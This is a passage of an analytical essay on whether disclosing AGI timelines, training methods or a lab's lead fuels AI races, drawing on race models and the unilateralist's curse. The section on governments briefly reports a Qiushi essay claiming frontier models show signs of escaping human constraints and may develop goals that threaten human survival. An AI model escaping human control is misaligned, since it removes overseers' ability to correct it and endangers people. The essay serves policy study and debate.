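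A third participant accepted that explaining why timelines are short could be harmful if the explanation pointed to an obscure line of research or gave new evidence for an unpopular one, which would make it a direction claim. Merely saying that timelines are short seemed harmless to this participant. OpenAI had published GPT-3 by 2021, and a company leader who had not decided to build larger models after seeing it would hardly do so because of another blog post. The participant made an exception for a famous scientist or politician who wrote in a leading newspaper that a focused project could build AGI now.

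Nobody in the debate named a researcher who took up scaling because of a claim about timelines. The same experimental results may also have prompted both the predictions and the research, since people who expected AGI soon were often watching the same results as the people who ran the experiments. If so, OpenAI might have built larger models even without public discussion of when AGI would arrive.

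The best first-hand evidence that warnings helped to start AI companies comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was one of the first people to warn that AGI could kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

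Altman had a motive to tease a prominent critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally. But he took part in the decision to start OpenAI and can report what influenced it. His claim about DeepMind is second-hand, though the company's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

Altman's writing from 2015 shows how a person can move from alarm about AI to building it. In February, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a May email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, he wrote that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men and several colleagues announced OpenAI that December.

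West's observation that belief and worry go together is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a worried person may decide that the safest course is to build AGI before somebody less careful does. Altman seems to have been moved more by the power of AGI and by which company was leading than by any particular date. A short timeline makes the same reasoning more urgent because it leaves less time to try anything else.

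### Governments

As simeon_c observed, it is difficult to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. Defence ministries have often pursued powerful technologies despite the danger. A minister who hears "AGI within two years" could respond with safety rules, a national AGI project or both.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI its top recommendation. A few months earlier, Aschenbrenner's essays had predicted a government AGI project. It is unclear whether the essays or any other claims about when AGI will arrive influenced the commissioners, who were already looking for ways to stay ahead of China.

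Some leaders have also moved towards caution. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to "pace the frontier" and that both Altman and Musk agreed, but it considers the phrase hollow. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

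Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Yet Beijing's own AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, and Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks, as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported.

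In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a still stronger warning. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

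The essay also condemned "individual countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. It argued that these actions had damaged trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It did not call for slower development. A follow-up article, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposed red lines for safety and permanent human control of AI, but also supported giving companies room to experiment. It suggested that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health.

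An official can accept that AGI is near and dangerous and still want their country to develop it quickly. Distrust makes this more likely. A Chinese official who hears an American company say "AGI is close, so everyone should slow down" may believe the claim but regard the advice as a trick. The company would then have given the official a reason to hurry when it meant to encourage restraint.

A government's decision to race may also depend less on when it expects AGI than on what it expects to gain by reaching it first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that expected AGI in two years but thought any lead would be brief would have less reason to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium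 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A speaker who gives a date can therefore reduce the danger by adding, if true, that the advantage may not last or that an accident would hurt everyone.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether clearer information would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and miscalculate. On this view, a fast and open race could be safer than a slow and secret one, so honest timeline claims would help. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller stresses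 that states act on what their leaders believe. If leaders feared that a rival was about to gain the ability to destroy their nuclear forces, they might attack first, even if no such ability was possible.

These experts offer arguments, but none of them measured what a government did after hearing a predicted date for AGI. In the Chinese and American cases, caution and competition grew together, often in the same document, so it is hard to say that timeline claims have pushed governments mainly in one direction.

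### What a warning can gain

Suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher gives a talk to 1,000 engineers, 400 of whom already expect AGI soon. The talk convinces 60 of the others, and 30 of those change jobs as a result, 20 to build AGI and 10 to work on making it safe. If 100,000 people were already building AGI and 1,000 were working on safety, the talk has enlarged the first group by 0.02% and the second by 1%. Although most of the people who changed jobs went to what a safety advocate would consider the wrong side, the talk probably did more good than harm.

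Two things could reverse that conclusion. Some safety work also makes models more useful, which speeds up development. People also differ enormously in how much influence they have, so averages would be misleading if one of the twenty started a leading AI company.

The other main benefit of saying that AGI is near is that people can prepare. David Mathers, another commenter on Elmore's post, argued that dramatic events generally go better when the people involved have had a chance to plan. tlevin listed decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before January 2029, the current US administration will make the most important choices about it. Donors who expect it soon should spend their money now, and safety research on today's models is more valuable if the models that matter will resemble them.

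Elmore doubts that dates help much, because a good plan should work whenever AGI arrives. David Manheim similarly argued that a government facing 90% unemployment or human extinction needs the same laws whether it has five years or seven. Neel Nanda thought the difference between two, five and 20 years matters for decisions, but that finer distinctions often don't. If Nanda is right, the researcher's estimate could help someone who had been planning for 2050 but would do little for someone already planning for 2029.

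A predicted date for AGI can also lead people who work on safety to make worse plans. Elmore describes people who gave up projects that would peak in 2029 and spent months looking for something faster, which turned out to be worse. Suppose a project finished in 2029 would do 100 units of good, but there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives first and makes it worthless. Its expected value is 50 units, so it is a better choice than a hurried substitute that is certain to do 30 units in 2027. People who treat a forecaster's median date as a deadline would choose the substitute. The researcher could reduce this harm by stating a range of probabilities instead of a single year.

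### When the date is wrong

A prediction can start a race even if it turns out to be wrong. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and converse. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular book that the United States might lose its lead. In 1983 the US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade, and Britain started the Alvey programme. Both governments were responding to Japan's goals long before anyone could see results, and the Japanese project ended without achieving most of those goals.

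Speakers who give a wrong date also lose credibility. titotal asked whether people would stop listening to someone whose bold prediction failed. The danger is greatest if AGI arrives a few years after the predicted date, because the public would have learned to ignore warnings by the time they mattered most. Optimists can reply that AI will keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so nobody will think the warnings were silly, but impressive and useful products may also convince people that AI is harmless. Politicians who staked their reputations on an early warning may also be slow to do so again.

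How much credibility a speaker loses depends partly on what they said. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expected people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk, to face some consequences for overestimating how near AGI was, but did not think their work was a mistake. Even if 76% of experts consider the current approach unlikely to lead to AGI, most of them could still give it a 10% chance, which is enough to justify preparing. Someone who says "there is a 10% chance by 2028" has not made an error if AGI does not arrive by then, but newspapers tend to report the year without the percentage.

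Advocates disagree about whether an early alarm uses up public attention. One of Elmore's readers cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too soon could spoil the chance of getting one when progress is fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that trying to time the push was too clever, and that people accept an idea more readily in a crisis if they have already had time to think about it.

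### How to find out

Learning whether timeline claims do harm requires knowing what the same people would have done without hearing them. An experiment could estimate this for investors. Researchers could give a large group of investors the same factual briefing on AI, then randomly vary whether they are told that AGI is likely within two years or within 20, and whether they are also told that it could be catastrophic. If titotal is right, investors told only that AGI is near will put the most money into AI developers. If West is right, many of those investors will start worrying about the danger without being told of it. The researchers would have to record actual investments and donations to safety work over the following year, since people often don't do what they say they will.

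Such a study would have to be large. If 10% of investors would back an AI developer anyway and being told that AGI is near raises this to 12%, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to keep the groups from discussing what they were told. And they would be deliberately spreading a claim that people who favor silence consider dangerous to spread, although most investors have now heard it elsewhere.

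Nobody can assign governments to groups at random, because too few governments could build AGI. Simulations are a partial substitute. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants play senior US officials facing an AGI crisis. Organisers could tell half the groups that AGI was two years away and the other half that it was 20 years away, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each half chose a crash programme. However, participants may be bolder than real officials, who would have to find the money and answer to voters.

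The average response to warnings about AGI could still be a misleading measure of their effect. If Altman's account is even roughly right, much of the effect of Yudkowsky's warnings came through a few listeners who went on to start or fund companies. Even a study with 3,800 investors in each group would probably include no one like that, and could correctly find that the typical listener did nothing.

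## What rivals do when they learn of each other's progress

The researcher could also disclose how far ahead their employer is of its nearest rival. That would change what both companies believe about their chances of winning, and so how many precautions each thinks it can take and still win. Game theorists have modelled such races by working out what each competitor would do if it expected the others to pursue their own interests. In these models, learning about a rival's progress can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

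### A race without luck

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

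The most capable team always wins, because the score involves no luck and the leader cuts its safety just enough to stay in front. Suppose one team leads another by 0.3, both know it, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the other team would overtake it by choosing 0.09, because a 9% chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore chooses 0.3. The other team could then draw level only by giving up all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If it had led by 1 or more, it could have been completely safe.

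Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know every team's capability (public information), only their own (private information), or no team's, including their own (no information). The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so cutting corners matters less when µ is large.

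| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With µ at 3 and full enmity, public information doubles the risk. Under private information, only a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety, so a reckless team can win only if both are weak. Under public information, two strong teams also cut corners if their capabilities are close. The difference grows as capabilities become more varied. With µ at 30, the risk would be about 0.15% under private information and 3.3% under public information.

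When µ and enmity are both low, public information is safer than private information. A leader that knows the size of its lead, and knows that its rival wouldn't much mind losing, can take more precautions. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level such a leader can choose, up to the maximum of 1. For a team that doesn't know how far along its rival is, the same change raises the safety level by only a third.

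Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability, because a team that cuts corners may be taking a risk to win a race it would have won anyway.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states race to build a powerful military technology. Each has a capability *x* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

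P₁ = exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, a coin toss decides the winner. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is enmity. State 1's expected payoff is therefore *s*₁P₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂(1 − P₁).

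Suppose two states have equal capability, η is 0.9, and both are completely safe. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Then one cuts its safety to 0.8, which puts it 0.2 ahead in performance. If *m* is 2, its chance of winning rises only to 60% and its expected payoff falls to 0.52, so it would have done better to stay safe. If *m* is 20, its chance of winning rises to 98% and its expected payoff rises to 0.79.

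The rival would respond by cutting its own safety. If both stopped at 0.8, they would again have equal chances and each would expect only 0.44, but at *m* = 20 both would cut further. Two states that know they are equal reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, at a safety level of 2/(η*m*) or 1, whichever is lower. This gives complete safety when *m* is 2, but a safety level of 0.11 and an 89% chance of disaster when *m* is 20.

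Public information about progress makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. With *m* at 10 and η at 0.9, two equal states each choose a safety level of 0.22, which gives a 78% chance of disaster. If one state leads by 1 instead, it chooses about 0.99 and wins roughly 90% of the time. The other state chooses only 0.21, but it rarely wins, so the chance of disaster falls to about 9%. Under private information, a state must choose one safety level without knowing which kind of race it is in.

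Which effect is larger depends on *m*. With µ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. As luck becomes more important, rivals that know they are equally capable quickly become safer, because cutting corners no longer wins the race. States that don't know their rival's capability respond more slowly. When *m* is close to 0, no state takes risks with either public or private information. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information, for any *m*.

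Public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, but high decisiveness is not enough. In the middle row of the table, which uses the same µ and η, the two risks become equal again as *m* grows without limit. If capabilities vary more, public information remains more dangerous even in that limit. The threshold of 6 applies to only one example, and nobody has measured *m* for the race to AGI.

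### What different disclosures change

The statement "Company A is close behind us" reveals a difference in capability, so the model covers it directly if everyone believes it. If the race is highly decisive, the statement could lead both companies to cut corners. If luck still matters a lot, it could be better for both to know, especially if one wrongly thought it was losing.

A rival that sees a training method demonstrated can learn what its own computers and staff could achieve. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to having no information, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. A demonstration moves them towards private information, which never makes the race safer in either model. It may also help a rival catch up. Neither model includes this effect, because both fix capabilities in advance.

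The claim that AGI is near may persuade listeners that the prize is larger, which raises η because losing would be worse, though it doesn't reveal who is ahead. It may also raise their estimate of *m*, since states that expect rapid and certain progress probably also expect a small lead to be decisive. In the model, races with a higher η or *m* are usually more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype could increase risk for this reason. But the model treats both numbers as fixed and known to both states, so it can be used to compare two races but not to show what happens when a newspaper interview changes one government's mind during a race.

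*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models how the nearness of AGI affects a race between two countries. The countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. Suppose that accelerating alone adds 20 to a country's expected gain from being first but imposes a shared loss of 10 when AGI arrives, for a net gain of 10. In each round before then, restraint is worth 1 more than accelerating. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving, the expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from accelerating and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from restraint, so restraint holds. At 20%, the figures are 2 and 0.8, and both countries accelerate.

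Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive soon. But their formula gives the opposite result if the shared cost is larger than the gain from being first. Suppose the shared cost is 30, and a country that accelerates gains 1 more per round until AGI arrives, then loses 10 on balance when it does. Countries will race when the chance of arrival is 5% but hold back when it is 20%. A claim that AGI is likely to arrive soon could therefore start a race if governments think AGI is mostly a prize, but end one if they think it is mostly a danger.

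Certainty that the technology can be built may also encourage racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used the same kind of winning function to study a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. They replaced *m* with a measure of technological uncertainty that works like 1/*m*. With uncertainty at 0.1 and two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, their formula makes a mutual pause stable if losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Raising the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers that threshold to about 0.76. They suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier, but they did not model it.

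### Rivals who can respond

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each competitor chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, which gives them another reason to reveal their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

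Pacing is harder to sustain when firms' new models stay hidden until release. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race and models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly starts racing will be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival can see it. Firms race however short this delay is if the risk of disaster is low enough, and they can sustain pacing despite any delay if the risk is high enough. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR follow their research from inside.

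The rival would learn from the researcher's leak where it stood on one day, but not whether the other firm sped up later. The leak could therefore have the harmful effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe without giving the firms a way to enforce restraint. Regular reports from an evaluator could have the same harmful effect, but they could also give the firms a way to enforce restraint.

Even then, faster information is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop but not restart, each learning only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. But when each firm is also unsure whether its rival would ever stop, a somewhat shorter delay can make matters worse. It makes waiting for the other firm to stop first more attractive, which can prevent both from stopping immediately.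 An immediate stop becomes stable again only when the delay is shorter still.

### Experiments and history

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The main planned comparison showed no difference in behaviour between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

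In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. After a round in which both had played safely, players who were ahead took fewer risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment also didn't vary what players knew about each other, and a player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so it doesn't test whether revealing progress makes a shared disaster more likely.

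If falling behind makes people reckless, learning that a rival is far ahead may be less calming than Emery-Xu and colleagues' model implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s to show how a mistaken belief about a large gap can be dangerous. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, American officials learned that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But by their own figures, the United States had more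 than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

One cited example of a close race is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. It showed the United States that it had underestimated Soviet progress and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite programme. The launch also made winning the race look more valuable, so it is hard to say how much of the American response came from learning that the Soviet Union was ahead.

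In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against changing one's mind much because of any single model, including their own, and advise checking a model's assumptions against real races. They also observe that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. That observation is now less useful, since OpenAI withheld the details of o1's training and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its own pace.

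## The unilateralist's curse: why well-meaning people disclose too often

Competitors in a technology race take risks because each wants to win, but a harmful disclosure can also come from a group with nothing to compete over. Suppose five people know the researcher's training method, all five want whatever is best for humanity, and publishing the method would do harm. Four judge this correctly and keep quiet. The fifth sincerely believes outside safety researchers need the method and posts it online, so the harm happens even though the other four judged correctly.

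*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this pattern the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take or block a step regardless of what the others think. If any one member can take the step, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, the most optimistic member decides for the group, so the group acts too often. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

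### The chance that somebody discloses

In the paper's model, *N* people each decide whether to disclose the same thing. The true value of disclosing it, *V*, is positive if disclosure would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm. Each person estimates *V* with a random error, *d*, and discloses if the estimate, *V* + *d*, is above zero. The errors are independent of one another.

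Let F(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. A person stays silent when *V* + *d* is zero or less, which happens when *d* is no larger than −*V*. The probability of that is F(−*V*). All *N* people stay silent with probability F(−*V*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one of them discloses is

P = 1 − F(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person stays silent with probability F(1), or 0.841, and so discloses 16% of the time. Five equally careful people all stay silent with probability 0.841⁵, or 0.42, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one of them discloses.

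| People who can disclose | Chance of a harmful disclosure (*V* = −1) | Chance of a beneficial disclosure (*V* = +1) | Average value if both cases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 58% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 82% | almost 100% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 97% | almost 100% | 0.02 |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% with four people. The formula gives 49.9% for four, so it takes a fifth.)

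Individuals are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but nearly all the group's mistakes are harmful disclosures. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that one overoptimistic person is enough to release something harmful, whereas the group loses a beneficial disclosure only if every member is too cautious. With five people and *V* at +1, the group loses the benefit in about one in 10,000 cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a flipside of the curse that works the same way. If one state learns how to align AI and shares the method, other states will probably adopt it.

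The last column of the table shows the net effect. A group of twenty publishes virtually everything worth publishing, but it also publishes nearly everything that isn't, and the harm cancels almost all of the benefit. Its score is barely above zero, which is what a group that never disclosed anything would score.

The chance of disclosure falls as the harm grows, because fewer people will mistake a very bad step for a good one. With five people, it is 95% when *V* is −0.1 but 11% when *V* is −2. The expected loss is greatest when *V* is close to −1, because the harm is substantial but someone may still mistake the disclosure for a good one. Adding people raises the risk, which approaches certainty unless the errors have an upper limit. If nobody could overestimate a disclosure's value by more than 0.9, a disclosure with a true value of −1 would never happen, however many people were able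 to make it.

### What has to be true of the group

Everyone in the model is unselfish and unbiased. Bias can add to the curse or partly offset it. If people underestimated the value of disclosing by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one of five people made the harmful disclosure would fall from 58% to 29%. With twenty people it would still be 75%, so general caution protects a small group much better than a large one.

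The curse requires a shared aim. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) assumes that everyone agrees on how good or bad each outcome would be. They disagree about publishing only because they have seen different evidence about what will follow.

The curse also depends on people's errors being at least partly independent. If all twenty people made the same error, they would act like one person, and the risk would be 16%. Colleagues at an AI company see many of the same results and hear the same forecasts, so their errors are probably correlated. If half the variance in each person's error came from a shared source, the risk would be about 41% with five people and 65% with twenty, compared with 58% and 97% if the errors were independent.

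Finally, the curse arises only if people act on their own estimates without considering what the others' silence implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that fully rational altruists would not do this, since each would account for the case in which nobody else discloses.

Real people seem to fall somewhere in between. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could make a risky event happen. They usually acted too often, because they went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they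 knew the stakes were high. The handful of people who know an important training method are in roughly that position, so the simple model may overestimate how likely they are to release it.

### Auctions, juries and prisoners

Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse to the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for a field worth the same to all of them. Each estimates its value, and the company with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and to overpay by more when there are more bidders.

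The underlying mistake is failing to consider what winning implies. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which buyers bid for an object whose seller knew its value. The seller accepted a bid only if the object was worth no more than that bid, so buyers should have treated acceptance as bad news. They bid 3.78 on average when the best bid was about 3. In another version, buyers bid 0.74 when the best bid was about 1, because they overlooked that a higher bid would win them more valuable objects.

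Unlike a bidder who overpays while seeking a profit and loses their own money, the person who posts the training method harms everyone while trying to help them.

The unilateralist's curse can occur even when a majority vote would be reliable. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a group judges a yes-or-no question independently and is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The people in the example meet this condition, since each is right 84% of the time, but adding more of them makes the outcome worse because they don't decide by majority vote. The average of twenty estimates would usually be within about 0.2 of the true value of −1. In a unilateralist situation, however, the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of the twenty would be about +0.87 on average.

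In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people's interests conflict. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. They already know the payoffs, so perfect information would not help them. Perfect information would remove the unilateralist's curse, because people who shared an aim and knew that *V* was negative would all stay silent.

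A commercial or military race is also a conflict of interests. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state weighs only its own gains and losses. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, better information about a rival's progress can even make such a race more dangerous.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may have moral status, classes the curse as a negative externality, a cost that people impose on others without their consent. A factory that pollutes a river also imposes such a cost, but its owner and the people downstream want different things, so asking them to compare their evidence may achieve nothing. People under the unilateralist's curse share a goal, which gives them good reason to compare their evidence.

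### When one person can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse: when a step needs everyone's cooperation, any member of the group can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only the giantess Þökk refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. As Armstrong observed, the most pessimistic person decides in such cases. The same formula applies with the signs reversed, so five people who can each block a step worth +1 will block it 58% of the time.

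Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions. Many vetoes reflect national interests, which the model doesn't cover. Some may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, and governments often defend their vetoes in those terms. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

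The curse and its mirror image can affect the same piece of information. Suppose five AI companies consider issuing a joint warning that AGI is near, with an agreed account of the evidence and of what governments should do. Any of the five can block the warning by refusing to sign, and any employee who has seen a draft can leak it. The public is then more likely to get the leak, without the companies' explanation, than the joint warning, even if nearly everyone involved would have preferred the warning.

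Many decisions fall between these extremes. The essay on digital minds describes a campaign that no organisation could start alone but any two could start together. A newspaper creates a similar situation when it refuses to print an insider's story until another insider confirms it. If ten people know a secret whose release has a value of −1, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them wants to release it, but a 49% chance that at least two do. The newspaper's rule doesn't stop someone who can post the secret directly.

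### Error, values and profit at an AI company

The number of people who can disclose a piece of information depends on what it is. Thousands of people could announce that they expect AGI within two years, and some of the most prominent already have, so the others protect little by staying quiet. Far fewer people know an unpublished training method. If a company expands the team that knows it from five people to twenty, the chance of a harmful release rises from 58% to 97% in the simplest version of the model.

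But the team may also disagree about values. One member may care mostly about people alive today, some of whom would live longer if AGI produced new medicines quickly. Another may care more about the many generations that would never exist if AGI caused human extinction. They could agree on every consequence of publishing the method and still disagree about whether to publish it.

The model explains only the part of a disagreement that better evidence and reasoning would remove. Suppose publishing is worth −1 by the values of four people on a team of five, and +1 by the values of the fifth. With the same random errors as before, the chance that somebody publishes is 92%. If all five knew exactly what would happen, the four would never publish and the fifth always would, so the chance would rise to 100%. The fifth would get what they wanted, though the four would still consider the outcome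 bad. If all five shared the majority's values, the same knowledge would cut the chance from 58% to zero.

Colleagues who disagree about publishing a method can look for the source of the disagreement by imagining that the facts were different. If the person who wants to publish would change their mind on learning that safety researchers had no use for the method, the disagreement is at least partly about evidence. If no such discovery would change their mind, it is probably about values or something they stand to gain.

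The unilateralist's curse concerns people who mean well, so it doesn't cover a company that publishes a result to attract customers or investors, even if the publication harms everyone else. The company may be right that publishing will increase its profits. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note that self-interested people can damage the common good because their interests differ from everyone else's or because they overestimate their own gain. Only the overestimate is an error, and it resembles the winner's curse more than the unilateralist's curse.

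Executives who sincerely believe that humanity will be safest if their company builds AGI first are harder to classify. They may share their critics' aim, but their income and status give them a reason to hold this belief. If that raised their estimates of the value of publishing by 0.5 on average, an executive who was the only person able to make a disclosure worth −1 would make it about 31% of the time instead of 16%. Researchers may have a similar bias. The essay on digital minds warns that people tend to overrate their own ideas, so whoever invented the training method may be a poor judge of whether to publish it.

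### Where institutions already contain the curse

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but asked how often it matters in practice. He thought it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world, although most cities could probably afford to. Governments have learned to settle such matters through long and tedious negotiations, which they developed mainly to solve coordination problems. Negotiating also reduces the curse, because the negotiators share information and compare their estimates of the benefits.

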